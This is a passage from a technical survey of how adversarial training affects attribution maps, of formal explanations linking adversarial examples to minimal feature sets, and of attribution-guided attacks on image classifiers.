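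$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y; \theta)\right]$$

A program approximates the inner maximum by running PGD on each batch of training examples. It then updates the weights using the altered inputs.

When $\epsilon$ is small, the most damaging attack moves each input feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, which increases the loss by about $\epsilon \sum_i |\partial L / \partial x_i|$. Adversarial training therefore penalises the sum of the absolute slopes, and gradient-based attributions depend on those slopes. At any attack size, the loss attributions sum to the increase in loss that the attack causes, so adversarial training also keeps down the largest such sum near each training example.

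### Weak features in one-layer models

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out the effect for one-layer models such as logistic regression. The labels are $y = \pm 1$ and the loss has the form $g(-y \, w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is convex and never decreases. The worst attack, as derived earlier, gives a loss of

$$g\left(\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y \, w \cdot x\right)$$

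where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Every unit of weight now costs $\epsilon$, however useful the feature is.

To measure usefulness, Chalasani and colleagues shift each feature so that its averages in the two classes lie equally far from zero on opposite sides. The feature's strength $a_i$ is then the average of $y x_i$. Their theorem covers a group of features that is independent of all the others once the label is known. If the group has some non-zero weights, one training step changes their size by an average of at most

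$$\overline{g'} \, (a_S - \epsilon)$$

Here $\overline{g'}$ is the average slope of $g$, which is never negative, and $a_S$ is the group's average strength. Both averages over the group count features in proportion to their weights, and a feature's strength counts as negative if its weight has the wrong sign. If $\epsilon$ is larger than $a_S$ and $\overline{g'}$ is positive, the weights shrink on average.

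An invented dataset has one strong feature, always equal to $y$, and 100 weak features, each equal to $0.1y$. Ordinary gradient descent from zero makes the weights proportional to the strengths, say 1 for the strong feature and 0.1 for each weak one. An input with $y = 1$ then has a score of 2, and the weak features together supply half of it. An attack with $\epsilon = 0.2$ lowers the score by $0.2 \times 11 = 2.2$, to −0.2, so the model's answer changes.

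Adversarial training with the same $\epsilon$ sets the weights on the weak features to zero. For positive weights, the quantity inside $g$ is $-0.8 w_1 + 0.1 \sum_j w_j$, where $j$ runs over the weak features, so any weight on them raises the loss. Negative weights on them raise it even more. The model then uses only the strong feature, and the attack can no longer change its answer.

The attributions change as follows:

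| Share of the weak features | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| IG from zero | 50% | 0% |
| Signed attack | 91% | 0% |
| Steepest descent | 50% | 0% |

The signed attack and IG disagree about the first model but agree completely about the second, because the second uses only one feature and both methods give it all the attribution. If every feature had a strength of 0.1, adversarial training with $\epsilon = 0.2$ would push all the weights to zero, and the model could not distinguish between inputs.

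The theorem describes the average effect of one update, not the weights at the end of training. It gives only an upper limit, so it shows that weak features shrink but not that strong ones grow. The independence condition is also hard to meet for photographs, because neighbouring pixels depend on each other even within a class.

### Sparse maps in deeper networks

In a one-layer model, IG assigns zero attribution to a feature with zero weight, so sparse weights give sparse maps. Chalasani and colleagues tested whether adversarial training also makes maps sparser in deeper networks. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all attributions have the same size and approaches 1 when a few features account for nearly all the attribution. They compared adversarial training with an l1 penalty, which adds the sum of absolute weights to the training loss. The table shows IG results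 relative to a model with ordinary training, with accuracy losses in percentage points.

| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, l1 penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

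The last two datasets are tables, and the group trained logistic regressions on them. In these models, the l1 penalty did about as well as adversarial training, but it did much worse in the convolutional networks trained on images. Sparse weights alone therefore don't explain the sparse maps in deep networks.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, look for the explanation in the input gradients. They study two-layer ReLU networks with an objective that matches adversarial training exactly for absolute-error loss and loosely for other losses. The number of examples and neurons grows without limit, while the attack size and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrink at matching rates. A subsequence of the best networks then approaches a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among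 all such classifiers, minimises

$$\int \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha [f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

The integral averages the sum of absolute slopes over the data. $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ measures the function's complexity by the size of the weights needed to represent it, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack size. The sum of absolute slopes appears because the attack's size is limited in the l-infinity norm. This penalty favours sparse gradients, since reducing a small slope to zero lowers the penalty by as much per unit as reducing a large one.

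The theorem assumes that the data have positive density throughout a bounded region and that training finds the best or nearly the best weights. In the limit, the penalty matters only if several classifiers tie for the lowest loss. For ordinary classifiers trained with cross-entropy, which is strictly convex in the score, the positive-density assumption rules out such ties, so the penalty has no effect. The result is more informative for absolute-error loss when the classes are equally likely in part of the input space, as in Lunk and colleagues' two-dimensional illustration. Their experiments, however, show that adversarial training lowers the average sum of absolute slopes at the attack sizes people use.

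### Stable attributions as a training goal

Chen and colleagues approached the same connection from the other side, by adding a penalty on attributions to the training loss. Robust attribution regularisation minimises the average of

$$L(x) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x, \epsilon)} s\left(\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x, x')\right)$$

where $\mathrm{IG}^L(x, x')$ attributes the change in loss between $x$ and a nearby input $x'$, and $s$ measures the size of the attributions. The method can also penalise attributions to neurons in a hidden layer.

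If $s$ is the plain sum and $\lambda = 1$, the objective is exactly adversarial training, whatever path or layer the user picks, because the loss at $x$ plus the largest gain is the worst-case loss. If $s$ adds up absolute values, attributions cannot cancel, so the penalty is generally stronger, except in the one-layer case covered earlier. A crude estimate of IG that uses only the gradient at $x$ turns the objective into an older method that penalises the size of the loss gradient.

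Chalasani and colleagues present the one-layer result as an equivalence between adversarial training and stable explanations. They wanted to limit the change in the IG map when the input moves and the baseline stays fixed, but they replaced this with the attributions between the two inputs, which they call intuitively not too different. The two quantities are equal for a linear score but can differ for a nonlinear loss. For example, the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - w \cdot x)$ with weights $(2, 2)$ is zero everywhere within a limit of 0.2 around the input $(1, 1)$, so the penalty is zero too. Yet with a baseline of zero, moving the input to $(1.2, 0.8)$ changes the IG map of the loss from $(-0.5, -0.5)$ to $(-0.6, -0.4)$. The equivalence is correct for the quantity in the theorem, but it doesn't guarantee stable maps from a fixed baseline.

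Chen and colleagues found that, in deep networks, their method consistently made attributions more stable than adversarial training did, with comparable resistance to ordinary attacks. They attacked the IG map for one photograph of a windflower without changing the model's answer. Only 0.1% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for a standard network, compared with 58.8% and 60.1% for two versions of their method. At the end of training, however, the attribution penalty was still much larger than the ordinary loss, so the optimisation problem may not have been solved. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) continues this work and also treats stable attribution as an extension of the objective for robust predictions.

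Testing stability is also computationally demanding, because an attack on a gradient-based map has to differentiate the gradient a second time. Inside each linear region of a ReLU network, these second derivatives are zero. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports that some earlier studies therefore changed the activation functions after training, so they tested a slightly different model from the one they had trained.

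### The distance between a saliency map and the boundary

If the gradient hardly changes between an input and the nearest decision boundary, a saliency map at the input should already describe that boundary. Wang and colleagues state this as a bound. Suppose the saliency map $g$ changes by at most $\lambda$ times the distance moved, and the nearest boundary point $x'$ lies within the neighbourhood where this holds. Then

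$$\lVert n - g(x) \rVert \le \lambda \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

where $n$ is the vector perpendicular to the boundary at $x'$. The proof takes one line because Wang and colleagues use BSM for $n$, despite its flaw with more than two classes.

Adversarial training pushes the boundary away, which loosens the bound, so the gradient must change much more slowly to keep the bound as tight. For a one-layer model with score $H(w \cdot x)$, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive $\lambda$ as the largest curvature $|H''|$ times the squared length of $w$, so smaller weights help tighten the bound.

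Wang and colleagues measured the gaps on ImageNet for four ResNet50 networks, using the l2 distance between each map and its boundary version.

| Training | Saliency map and BSM | IG and BIG | IG and AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.48 | 17.07 | 13.52 |
| l2 attacks of size 3.0 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| l-infinity attacks of size 4/255 | 2.25 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| l-infinity attacks of size 8/255 | 1.61 | 1.45 | 0.86 |

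The gap between the saliency map and BSM fell about twentyfold with l2 adversarial training, even though the nearest boundary point the attacks found was nearly five times as far away. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from about 60 to 1.2. Failed attacks can't explain the whole improvement, because the search succeeded for about 99% of images on the two l-infinity networks.

But an l2 distance depends on the size of the maps as well as their direction. The gradients $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$ are about 14 apart. Dividing both by 20 reduces the distance to about 0.7, although they are still perpendicular. Adversarial training makes gradients smaller, so some of the reported agreement may come from this shrinkage alone. The angle between the maps would be a better measure.

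In Wang and colleagues' localisation tests, BIG's lead over IG in the share of positive attribution inside the object's box grew from 4 percentage points on the standard network to 9 on the l2-trained one (74% against 65%). These scores don't support their conclusion that IG on a robust model gives "effectively identical explanations" to the boundary methods with much less computation.

### The smoothing theorem

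Wang and colleagues also consider randomised smoothing, which averages a model's output over many noisy copies of the input. Their theorem covers a single ReLU unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the gradient doesn't become too small near the input, the gap between the saliency maps at the input and at the nearest adversarial example has an upper bound proportional to $1/\sigma$.

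The published proof substitutes a lower limit on the distance to the boundary where it needs an upper one, but a direct calculation gives the same rate if the boundary stays at a fixed distance. The smoothed unit has the gradient

$$w \, \Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot x}{\sigma \lVert w \rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gradient changes with distance at a rate of at most about $0.4 \lVert w \rVert / \sigma$. It also always points along $w$, so the maps can differ only in length. The theorem therefore doesn't address the harder problem in deep networks, where the gradient at the input may point in a different direction from the one at the boundary. For that case the evidence is experimental. On 500 ImageNet images, Wang and colleagues found that the gap in a smoothed ResNet50 shrank as they added more noise.

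Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary's shape in CIFAR-10 networks. They searched for the boundary point closest to an image, then for more points in directions at right angles to all the earlier directions. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and made it flatter, and the training method had a larger effect than the architecture or test accuracy. A flatter boundary should make boundary maps less sensitive to where an attack lands, although it doesn't guarantee a constant gradient between the boundary and the input. Adversarial training also usually increased the number of wrong classes near an image, so the class an attack reaches may matter more.

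### Adding feature-map smoothing

Bhusal and colleagues tested whether smoothing inside the network improves the attribution maps of adversarially trained models. After the first convolutional or residual block, they blurred each feature map with a Gaussian filter, mixed the channels with learned weights, and added the result to the original features. They then trained the network adversarially as usual. The table gives results for the plain gradient.

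| Dataset | Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gini | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Output instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gini | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Output instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Gini | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Output instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Output instability is the change in the map divided by the change in the logits, so lower values are better. Bhusal and colleagues call it relative output stability. Adversarial training increased it on all three datasets. Smoothing reduced it, though very little on CIFAR-10, and never to the standard model's level. The measure may overstate the instability of robust models, because training that keeps the logits steady makes the denominator smaller. When the researchers added random noise to the inputs and compared only the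 maps, adversarial training made the maps more stable, and smoothing improved their stability further.

The robust models were less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% with adversarial training and to 80.8% with smoothing. On ImageNette, it fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with smoothing, while accuracy under attack reached only 13.5%.

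### Why robust gradients look meaningful

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported that the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with edges and other features that people notice. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned, and they disagree about what causes the alignment. Large attacks on adversarially trained networks tend to give the image visible characteristics of another class, so the attack path can resemble a counterfactual explanation.

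On the standard ResNet50, BSM, which takes the gradient at the boundary, put 47% of its positive attribution inside the object's box, the same as the plain gradient. Both reached 60% on the l2-trained network, so most of the improvement in these maps came from changing the model. Wang and colleagues explain the effect of adversarial training by the match between gradients and nearby boundaries, but if that were the main cause, BSM should have produced a similar improvement on the standard network.

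Sparse gradients explain the clean backgrounds, but not why the remaining pixels should lie on the object. This explanation also depends on the use of l-infinity attacks. With l2 attacks, the corresponding penalty is on the ordinary length of the gradient and doesn't push individual values to zero, yet the l2-trained network also localised objects better than the standard one.

Classifiers can have perceptually aligned gradients without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) showed that models don't need to be highly robust either. Networks trained against small attacks also had aligned gradients, and their accuracy was comparable to that of standard networks. Conversely,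 Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients and found that they became substantially more robust.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers an explanation that may apply to these cases. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. If a model is insensitive to changes that lead out of this part, its gradients consist mostly of changes between realistic images, which look meaningful to people. The paper also notes that the gradients of robust models resemble the score of a diffusion model, which is the direction in which an image becomes more probable. Training against small attacks might be enough to make a model insensitive to changes that lead to unrealistic images without making it hard to fool, but this is an inference from the two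 papers rather than a tested result.

### Meaningful to people or faithful to the model?

A noisy gradient can correctly describe a model that responds to many scattered pixels. In the invented dataset, IG correctly gave the 100 weak features half the credit in the first model, because they supplied half the score. Adversarial training gave a simpler map by producing a different model, so a map from the robust model doesn't explain the standard model's decisions.

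Bhusal and colleagues measured both appearance and faithfulness. They showed 65 graduate students gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without revealing which model each map came from. The students rated on a five-point scale whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rating was 2.08 for standard training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. When they saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed version as the easiest to understand.

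The faithfulness scores barely matched these ratings. Bhusal and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far accuracy fell, and a larger fall meant a higher score. Adversarial training changed the score for plain gradients from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10. Smoothing then raised both scores by 0.01 to 0.02. The IG score on CIFAR-10 improved more, from 0.42 to 0.49, but the students didn't rate IG maps.

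Trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08 with adversarial training, although the adversarially trained models were about ten percentage points less accurate on both datasets. The students may have been judging how sensible the map looked, since they could not check it against the model's behaviour. In a stricter study, students would use the map to predict how altering the image changes the model's answer.

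## Exact links between adversarial examples and minimal sets of features

An attribution map does not guarantee how the model will respond if the input changes. Researchers in formal explainability, who use automated reasoning tools to prove statements about a model, look for explanations that do: a small set of features that fixes the model's output whatever values the other features take. This search requires finding adversarial examples or proving that none exist, and a theorem links the two problems.

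### Global explanations and counterexamples

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves a version of the link that doesn't depend on a distance limit or a particular input. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that forces a given answer, whatever values the other features take. A counterexample is a minimal set of values that forces a different answer. The theorem states that every explanation and every counterexample assign different values to at least one feature. Otherwise, some input would match both, and the model would have to give it two answers.

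They illustrate this with a few rules that predict whether a customer will wait for a restaurant table. The rules have two explanations for "wait":

- The restaurant is partly full and the estimated wait is at most an hour.
- It is a weekend, the price is below the top bracket and the estimated wait is at most an hour.

There are three counterexamples:

- The estimated wait is over an hour.
- It is a weekday and the restaurant is not partly full.
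- The price is in the top bracket and the restaurant is not partly full.

The weekend explanation contradicts the first of these on the wait, the second on the day and the third on the price. The other explanation contradicts the first on the wait, and the second and third on how full the restaurant is.

A counterexample also leads to an adversarial example. We take the counterexample closest to the input, change the input's values to match it, and leave the rest unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a customer is at an expensive, partly full restaurant on a weekday, with a wait of at most ten minutes. Changing only how full the restaurant is makes the input match a counterexample, which reverses the prediction.

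Ignatiev and his co-authors also tested small networks that tell handwritten 5s from 6s. To keep the number of sets manageable, they made every pixel black or white and let only a small patch vary. For a 5 with a patch of 20 pixels, they found one counterexample, an all-white patch, which changed the network's answer to 6. They also found 20 explanations, each a single black pixel. The theorem requires this pattern, because one black pixel is enough to contradict an all-white patch.

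### Minimal sets for a single input

Attacks usually start from one input and stay within a distance limit. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) distinguishes the 2019 theorem from a later one that covers single inputs and builds on Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) added the distance limit.

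Let $v$ be the input, $c$ the model's answer and $\epsilon$ the limit. The theorem concerns two kinds of feature set:

- A set $S$ is sufficient if the model answers $c$ for every input within $\epsilon$ of $v$ that has the same values as $v$ on the features in $S$.
- A set $C$ is a change set if some input within $\epsilon$ of $v$ gets a different answer and differs from $v$ only on features in $C$.

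Either kind of set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it lose its property. Researchers call minimal sufficient sets abductive explanations and minimal change sets contrastive explanations.

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. Both $\{3\}$ and $\{1, 2\}$ are hitting sets for the collection of $\{1, 3\}$ and $\{2, 3\}$. They are minimal, because if any member were removed, the result would no longer be a hitting set. The set $\{1, 3\}$ is also a hitting set but not a minimal one, because $\{3\}$ is enough.

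Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal change sets, and vice versa. Fixing the features in $S$ leaves all the others free. If $S$ misses a change set, every feature in that change set is free, so the answer can change. If $S$ hits every minimal change set, no change set is entirely free, so the answer can't change. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets, and the minimal ones coincide. The same argument works with sufficient sets and change sets exchanged.

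*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) gives an example of a network with three inputs, each 0 or 1. At $(1, 1, 1)$, the minimal sufficient sets of features are $\{1, 2\}$ and $\{3\}$. By the duality, the minimal change sets are $\{1, 3\}$ and $\{2, 3\}$. A minimal set need not be the smallest one, since $\{1, 2\}$ is minimal but $\{3\}$ has fewer features.

The features altered in an adversarial example always form a change set, because altering them changed the model's answer. They therefore contain at least one minimal change set, but may also include many unnecessary features. A signed-gradient attack generally alters every feature in the input. In *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) used the altered pixels of one adversarial example as a starting point. These pixels made up 49% to 72% of the image on three networks for handwritten digits,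 but 99% on two networks for traffic signs.

### A three-feature example

Huang and Marques-Silva use a classifier that answers 1 if

$$0 < x_1 < 2 \quad \text{and} \quad 4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$$

and otherwise answers 0. At the input $(1, 1, 1)$ the answer is 1. They measure distance with the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the features, and set the limit at 1.

Changing $x_1$ to 0 or 2 uses up the whole limit and changes the answer, so $\{1\}$ is a change set. If $x_1$ stays at 1, the answer changes only when $x_2 + x_3$ exceeds 4. The sum starts at 2 and can reach only 3 within the limit, so the answer stays at 1 and $\{1\}$ is also a sufficient set. It is the only minimal set of each kind.

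Without a distance limit, any feature can change the answer on its own. For example, raising $x_2$ to 4 makes $x_2 + x_3$ equal to 5, which is more than $4x_1$. We then have to fix all three features to guarantee the answer. Working through the other distances gives the following results:

| l1 distance limit | Minimal change sets | Minimal sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | None | Empty |
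| Above 0.5, up to 2 | {1} | {1} |
| Above 2 | {1}, {2} and {3} | {1, 2, 3} |

The first threshold is 0.5 because lowering $x_1$ just below 0.5 makes $4x_1$ less than 2. In the first row, no adversarial example exists, so the answer stays the same even if we fix no features.

A larger limit can also replace minimal sets instead of adding to them. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a two-feature classifier with the input $(1, 1)$, where the answer changes at $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. Suppose it changes nowhere else. With an l-infinity limit of 0.5, the only minimal change set is $\{1, 2\}$, so fixing either feature is sufficient. With a limit of 1, each feature is a change set by itself, and the only minimal sufficient set is $\{1, 2\}$. The number of minimal sufficient sets falls from two to one, which contradicts their statement that it never decreases as the distance grows.

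### Freeing one feature at a time

A program can find a minimal sufficient set without listing any change sets, provided it has a tool that decides whether an adversarial example exists when some features must keep their values. Huang and Marques-Silva adapt a standard algorithm:

1. Start with every feature fixed at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature.
3. Ask the tool whether an adversarial example exists within the distance limit, given the features that are still fixed.
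4. If one exists, fix the feature again. If none exists, leave it free.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every feature has had its turn, and return the fixed features.

In the three-feature example with a limit of 1, freeing $x_1$ allows an adversarial example, so the program fixes it again. Freeing $x_2$ and then $x_3$ allows none, so the program returns $\{1\}$. The result is always minimal, because if freeing a feature allows an adversarial example, freeing it still allows one after the program has freed others.

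The order in which the program tries to free features affects which minimal set it finds. In Bassan and Katz's network, starting with feature 1 leads to $\{3\}$, but starting with feature 3 leads to $\{1, 2\}$. Bassan and Katz therefore try to free the least important features first, as ranked by a heuristic. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, point out that this is circular, since the user wanted the explanation to find out which features are important. However, a poor ranking can only make the set larger, because the tool still checks every step. Attributions are therefore safe to use for the ranking, though they don't always work well. Izza and Marques-Silva tried LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input, and found that it worked much worse than ranking pixels by sensitivity.

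The program cannot save time by testing each feature separately and then freeing all that pass. In the two-feature classifier with a limit of 0.5, freeing either feature alone cannot change the answer, but freeing both can.

### Why the search must be complete

The algorithm relies on the tool finding an adversarial example whenever there is one. If the tool misses an example, the algorithm frees a feature that should have stayed fixed. It then returns a set that is too small, and the set's guarantee is false.

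Gradient attacks such as PGD can miss adversarial examples in this way. For example, if the model's answer changes when the earlier flat function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ falls below 0.5, then moving from $x = 2$ to $x = 0$ changes the answer and stays within a distance limit of 2. A signed-gradient attack starting at $x = 2$ stalls because the gradient there is zero. The program would then wrongly conclude that no adversarial example exists and return the empty set, which implies that the answer cannot change. A random start might avoid the problem here, but it can't guarantee success in general.

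Formal verifiers can guarantee that no adversarial example exists within the distance limit. Marabou, which Huang and Marques-Silva used, translates the network and the limit into constraints, then either finds an input that satisfies them or proves that there is none. The problem is NP-complete, so a verifier may run out of time. The program should then act as if an adversarial example existed and keep the feature fixed. The resulting set is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features.

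An attack can still reduce the number of calls to the verifier. Any adversarial example it finds proves that a feature must stay fixed, so the verifier has to check whether a feature can be free only when the attack fails.

Change sets are less sensitive to a failed search. To find a change set, the program starts with every feature free and fixes them one at a time, as long as an adversarial example still exists. If a gradient attack misses an example, the program keeps an unnecessary feature in the set, but the last adversarial example found still proves that the set is a change set.

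Bassan and Katz use change sets to estimate how much larger a sufficient set is than the smallest possible one. Every sufficient set must contain each feature that can change the answer by itself, such as a pixel found by a one-pixel attack. It must also contain at least one feature from every change set of two features. The smallest number of features that can meet both requirements is a lower bound on the size of any sufficient set. If a sufficient set has seven features and the lower bound is five, the set is at most 7/5 times as large as the smallest one. The bound is still valid if some change sets are missed, though it may be lower.

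### How large a network the methods can handle

Earlier programs could compute formal explanations only for networks with a few tens of ReLU units. Huang and Marques-Silva computed distance-limited explanations for 45 networks with 300 units each, from the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Each explanation took only five queries because the networks have five input features, but a single query could run for up to 80 minutes before timing out. Queries took longer with a distance limit of 0.1 than with 0.05 because the verifier had more inputs to rule out.

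Images have far more features. Izza and Marques-Silva searched for minimal change sets on MNIST digits and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs. They compared a binary search, which tests blocks of pixels together, with a parallel version that ran 30 processes. Each run had a limit of four hours.

| Network | l-infinity limit | Binary search, runs timed out | Parallel search, average time | Average set size (pixels) |
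|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small dense | 0.08 | 35% | 91 s | 66 |
| MNIST, dense | 0.08 | 20% | 588 s | 186 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.15 | 100% | 933 s | 572 |
| GTSRB, small convolutional | 0.008 | 100% | 18 s | 130 |
| GTSRB, dense | 0.15 | 100% | 68 s | 216 |

The parallel search finished on every image. The binary search sometimes timed out, but when it finished, it took about as long on average (75 seconds on the first network and 611 on the second), so the extra processors mainly reduced timeouts. The sets can be hard to read. A minimal change set of 572 pixels covers nearly three quarters of a 784-pixel MNIST image.

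Finding the smallest sufficient set is even harder. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that this is feasible only for networks with up to 20 to 60 ReLU units. For larger networks, programs can find sufficient sets but can't guarantee that these sets are the smallest.

Recent work tries to reduce the computation the queries need. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) combines the one-at-a-time algorithm with abstraction, which replaces the network with a simpler one and refines it when necessary. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) uses the fact that the queries for one explanation differ only in which features are fixed. *Slice and Explain* (2026) keeps the stronger requirement that the answer must hold over each free feature's whole range, not just within a distance limit.

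Boumazouza and colleagues went furthest in network size by giving up exact verification in the main stage of their method, FAME. They compute a linear upper limit on how far each wrong class could get ahead of the correct one. For wrong class $i$, let $b_i$ be this limit at the original input, and let $c_{ij}$ be the most that freeing feature $j$ could add to it. The program can free a whole group $A$ at once if

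$$\max_i \left( b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \right) \le 0$$

For example, suppose there is one wrong class with $b = -1$, and three features could add 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The program can free any two of them but not all three, because $0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5$ is more than 1. Choosing the largest possible group is a knapsack problem, in which you pack as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit.

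The linear limits overestimate the range of the network's outputs, so the resulting set is sufficient but may be larger than necessary. If the limits are very loose, the program can't free any features. To measure the excess, Boumazouza and colleagues run adversarial attacks to confirm which features must stay fixed, then optionally use VeriX+, an exact method, to remove the unnecessary ones. They report smaller sets and shorter running times than VeriX+ alone on medium and large networks. They also claim the first formal explanations of this approximate kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

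### Sets compared with path attributions

Unlike a path attribution, the minimal sets depend on every input within the distance limit, so they don't change with the path or with the attack that found an adversarial example. They also depend only on the model's answers, so two networks that always give the same answers have the same sets, and the user doesn't need to choose between logits and probabilities.

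The earlier example with the score $2x_1 + x_2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ shows the difference. The answer at $(2, 1)$ changes when the score falls to 1. IG gave the features shares of 1.2 and 0.8 from the nearest boundary point, but 0 and 2 from the point $(2, -1)$. With an l2 limit of 1.9, the answer changes only if both features move, so $\{1, 2\}$ is the minimal change set and fixing either feature is enough to guarantee the answer. With a limit of 2, each feature can change the answer by itself, so both must stay fixed to guarantee it. Neither result supports reading the 0 in the second attribution as a sign that $x_1$ doesn't matter.

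However, the sets do not measure how much each feature matters. For example, the score $3x_1 - x_2$ is 1 at $(1, 2)$, and the answer changes when the score falls to 0. With an l-infinity limit of 0.3, moving $x_1$ lowers the score by up to 0.9 and moving $x_2$ lowers it by up to 0.3, so the answer changes only if both move. The two features therefore have the same role in the minimal sets, although $x_1$ would account for three quarters of the drop in a signed attack.

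The user has to choose a distance instead of a baseline, and the three-feature example shows how much this choice matters. If the distance is too small, the sufficient set is empty and doesn't identify which features support the answer. An empty set is more likely with an adversarially trained model.

### Attributions from counting sets

Counting how often each feature appears in the minimal sets turns them into scores. Izza and Marques-Silva define the score of feature $i$ as

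$$\mathrm{FFA}(i) = \frac{\text{number of minimal change sets that contain } i}{\text{number of minimal change sets}}$$

In Bassan and Katz's network, the minimal change sets are $\{1, 3\}$ and $\{2, 3\}$, so features 1 and 2 each score 0.5 and feature 3 scores 1. If we counted the minimal sufficient sets, $\{1, 2\}$ and $\{3\}$, every feature would score 0.5. The two counts can therefore rank features differently. However, Marques-Silva notes that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal change set, so both counts always give zero to the same features.

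To list the sets, Izza and Marques-Silva's program repeatedly splits the features into a free group and a fixed group. If the free group contains a change set, the program shrinks the group to a minimal change set. Otherwise, the fixed group is sufficient, and the program shrinks it to a minimal sufficient set. It then rules out splits that would lead to the same set again.

An image can have exponentially many change sets, so the program stopped after finding 100 per image. This took about four minutes on average for traffic signs and two hours for digits. For one traffic sign, the sets contained 59 pixels on average and 160 different pixels altogether, so many pixels appeared in more than one set. A score of zero doesn't prove that a pixel is irrelevant, because the pixel might appear in a set that the program didn't find.

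These scores also lack completeness, because they add up to the average size of the sets regardless of how much the model's score changes. That average is 2 for Bassan and Katz's network and about 59 for the traffic sign.

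## Using attributions to build attacks

Some researchers use attributions to decide how an attack should change an image. If such an attack works well, the attribution must contain some information about the model. The kind of information depends on which parts of the attribution the attack uses.

### Choosing which pixels to change

An early example comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. Instead of moving every pixel a little, their attack makes larger changes to a few pixels and uses an "adversarial saliency map" to choose them. To build the map, the program computes the slope of every class's score with respect to every pixel. As *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains, the map rejects a pixel if raising it would lower the target class's score or raise the combined scores of the other classes. Every remaining pixel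 $i$ receives

$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \left| \sum_{j \ne t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

where $F_t$ is the score of the target class. The attack changes the highest-ranked pixels, recomputes the map and repeats. To choose pixels to darken, the signs in the two conditions are reversed.

The second factor changes the attack on the three-class model used earlier, whose logits for A, B and C are $x_1 + x_2$, $1 - x_1$ and $x_1 - x_2$. The signed attack from $(1, 1)$ towards C raised $x_1$, although this raises A's logit as much as C's. The saliency map gives $x_1$ a score of zero, so an attack that follows it lowers only $x_2$ and reaches the boundary at $(1, 0)$ instead of $(2, 0)$. If the scores are probabilities, the slopes of all the classes sum to zero and the formula reduces to the square of the target's slope, so the map ranks pixels exactly as a plain gradient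 would.

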